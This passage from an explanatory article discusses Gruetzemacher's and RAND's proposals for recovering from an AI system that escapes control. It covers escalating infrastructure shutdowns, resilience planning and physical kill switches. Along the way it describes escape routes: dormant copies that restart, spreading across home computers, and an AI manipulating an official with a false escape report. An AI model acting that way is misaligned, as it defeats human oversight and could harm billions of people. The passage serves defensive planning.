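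If an AI system deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe measures, each authorised by more senior people than the last. The developer might begin by isolating one data centre. If that failed, governments could shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. As a last resort, they could cut electricity and stop factories, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the danger had passed.

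Confirming this would be difficult because the system might leave dormant copies that restart when governments restore the network. Gruetzemacher proposes first bringing computers back in a restricted "safe mode" so people can examine them. Replacing the infrastructure would provide more certainty, but Gruetzemacher doubts governments would do so except after an extreme disaster.

Shutting down data centres or parts of the internet works only if the authorities can reach and control the infrastructure the system depends on. A system spread across millions of home computers might survive the closure of every large data centre. If officials cannot tell which computers it is using, Gruetzemacher expects that they may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which would harm many more people. RAND's Vermeer, whose 2025 analysis Gruetzemacher discusses, thinks shutting down the entire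 global internet would be particularly difficult. Vermeer also proposed using another AI system to hunt the first, but Gruetzemacher warns that the hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. If so, people would need a recovery path for the hunter too.

The other half of Gruetzemacher's plan is resilience, which means preparing society so that an emergency does less harm. Food reserves, medicine supplies and spare power equipment would make a shutdown less dangerous, so leaders might be more willing to order one. The wholesaler's pen-and-paper system serves the same purpose on a smaller scale. These preparations would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify to people who doubt that an AI system will ever escape control.

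Resilience can also mean removing a system's easiest routes to power. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggested in 2025 that designers base security on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. A superintelligent system would then have to rely more on riskier methods, such as persuading people. Gruetzemacher's examples include hardware that makes autonomous machines wait for cryptographic authorisation, and physical controls that let people shut down power infrastructure quickly.

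The second example raises the original problem on a national scale. A control that lets people quickly switch off a country's electricity would be a recovery path, but also a very attractive target for saboteurs and foreign governments. An AI system trying to cause harm might only need to persuade an official that another AI system had escaped, so that the official would use the control.
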